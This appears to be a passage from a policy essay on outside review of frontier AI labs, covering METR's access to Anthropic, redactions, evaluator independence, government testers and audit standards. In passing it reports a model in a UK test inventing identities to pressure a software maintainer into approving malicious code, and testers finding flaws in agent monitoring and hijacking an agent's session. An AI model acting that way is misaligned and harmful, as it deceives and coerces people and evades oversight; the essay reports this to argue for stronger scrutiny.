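| Speed of progress, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

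The equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees worked on the November assessment, studying data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They had not asked to try those models.

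Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

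### What the public report left out

On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which Anthropic sets at a doubling. METR wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

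*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement with its private report. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private report, it gave a central estimate just under a factor of two and suggested that this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the figures for one leading indicator.

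Anthropic's public statement was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. This mattered because a reader of the public report would not have known how close Anthropic might be to its threshold. An auditor who checked only for false statements could have missed this, and METR probably would have too without access to the private version.

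Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's review. The review may have had little influence on that decision, but the sequence at least shows that METR's concern was reasonable.

However, the review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it discussed. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made more than seven months of progress at the earlier rate in that time. METR could still correct the public account of those models, but it was too late to influence how the company used them that summer.

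### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said this was meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

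Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commercial interests, because a detailed account of how the company had sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so readers needed the redacted evidence to judge it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows where the gaps are. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

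A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed another Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. The contrast suggests that outsiders will see least in the area where Anthropic says it has met its threshold. It doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic has become more secretive, since information about faster research is more useful to a competitor than most evidence about whether a model might sabotage its developers.

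Anthropic also narrowed the review midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had reached no conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. But METR could not insist on the check, and the Gujarat inspectors did best when they chose their own targets.

### How independent is METR?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and office space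 but can still require some redactions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, whereas Anthropic can send METR away. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses money from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars.

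Gyges also points out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, helped to pay for the organisation METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run it, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly cut its ties to the funder, but Gyges suspects that a recent $10 million grant came indirectly from the same source, while conceding that there is no proof the funder intended this.

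Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR probably meets the financial part better than Gyges concedes. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could presumably survive the loss of Anthropic's free tokens. Losing access would be much more damaging, and METR acknowledged that its criticism of redactions could affect the access companies give it in future. During the November assessment, Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work.

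METR's conduct is evidence in its favour. It published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's report in the month the company planned to sell shares to the public, and it told readers about the redactions. But the finding was that Anthropic was advancing faster than it had said, which investors may have liked. METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would prevent an important Anthropic launch.

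METR has no authority to stop anything, so Gyges is right that the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading, but its reviews can still be useful. With a handful of people, METR noticed a miscounted survey answer and found that a public report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Bot Mutiny also reports that during a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, though METR had not verified this.

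### Testers who work for governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex, also examine companies' models. Taxpayers fund them, so no company can threaten their income. They can draw on knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that governments do not share with private reviewers.

In September 2025, OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of the work of the American centre and the British institute. The American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Its testers combined them with a known technique and could take control of the agent's computer session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections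 against biological misuse. These are clear successes because the testers found specific faults that OpenAI could repair.

But neither institute began with the power to block a release, and both have relied on companies for access. Reporting a problem that a company can fix in a day is also a much weaker test of its willingness to listen than reporting one that would take months.

Outside testing carries its own risks. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. Outside testers therefore need the same secure environments and monitoring as the companies' own staff.

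### Auditing needs something to audit against

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, auditors monitor a company continuously and can give reliable answers even if it tries to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

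These levels help because a company that gives outsiders a week to review a model can claim outside review just as one that gives them access to its internal systems can. METR's November assessment went well beyond a brief test, but it could not meet the highest standard because Anthropic could withhold access and drop questions.

An audit is also only as strict as the rule it checks, which is a good reason for Gallagher's proposal that an outside body write the standards, as in accounting.

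Accounting also offers a warning about reviewers who are paid by the companies they review. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, to hire the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

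This reform is weaker than Gujarat's because companies still pay their auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the public board found that 46% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The board picks risky audits to inspect, so the overall rate is probably lower. Even so, auditors make many mistakes when working to detailed standards written by others, and the public knows this only because the board inspects their work.

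In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is too early to audit AI companies' safety claims. Accountants agree on how to count money, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks outside reviewers should work more like scientists, gathering new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge whether the reviewers had done a good job.

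Cotra's objection is strongest for loss of control, the danger she is writing about. It is much weaker for simpler questions, such as whether a company finished a required test before release, whether its monitors were on, or who signed a waiver. An auditor can answer these without a science of AI risk. Checks like these would have covered several of the lapses described earlier. An outside body could start with standards for such records and add standards for the tests themselves as the science improves.

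### Too few reviewers, too many secrets, too little time

Qualified reviewers are scarce, and the companies they review also want to hire them. Anthropic has added SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture to its evaluators, which will help if their staff have the right skills. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as much as access, according to EconoTimes. A common fund would make it easier to train and keep reviewers. A 0.1% levy on annual revenue of $20 billion, about what Anthropic was earning early in 2026, would raise $20 million a year from one company. An independent body could then assign the reviewers, as in Gujarat, so that none of them would depend on the company under review for the job.

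Secrecy is harder to deal with, because publishing everything could help thieves and rivals. But Anthropic decides which parts of METR's findings are too sensitive to publish, so the company under review controls which evidence the public sees. Someone else who has seen the full text, such as a government official or another evaluator, could make that decision instead. Some redactions could also expire. A detail about research methods that would give away an advantage today may be harmless in a year, and publishing it then would still let outsiders check whether the reviewers were right.

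Companies also object that waiting for reviewers would slow down every release. The objection is fair for a months-long review of each small update, which can delay a useful security fix. Reviewers who already work inside a company can avoid some of the delay by starting before the final version is ready. They may add no delay if they work during the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. METR had ten business days, also two weeks, with Mythos 5.1 and called its assessment preliminary. Two weeks is too short for a laboratory study, but it would be long enough for an outside reviewer to say whether the model needed a longer wait.
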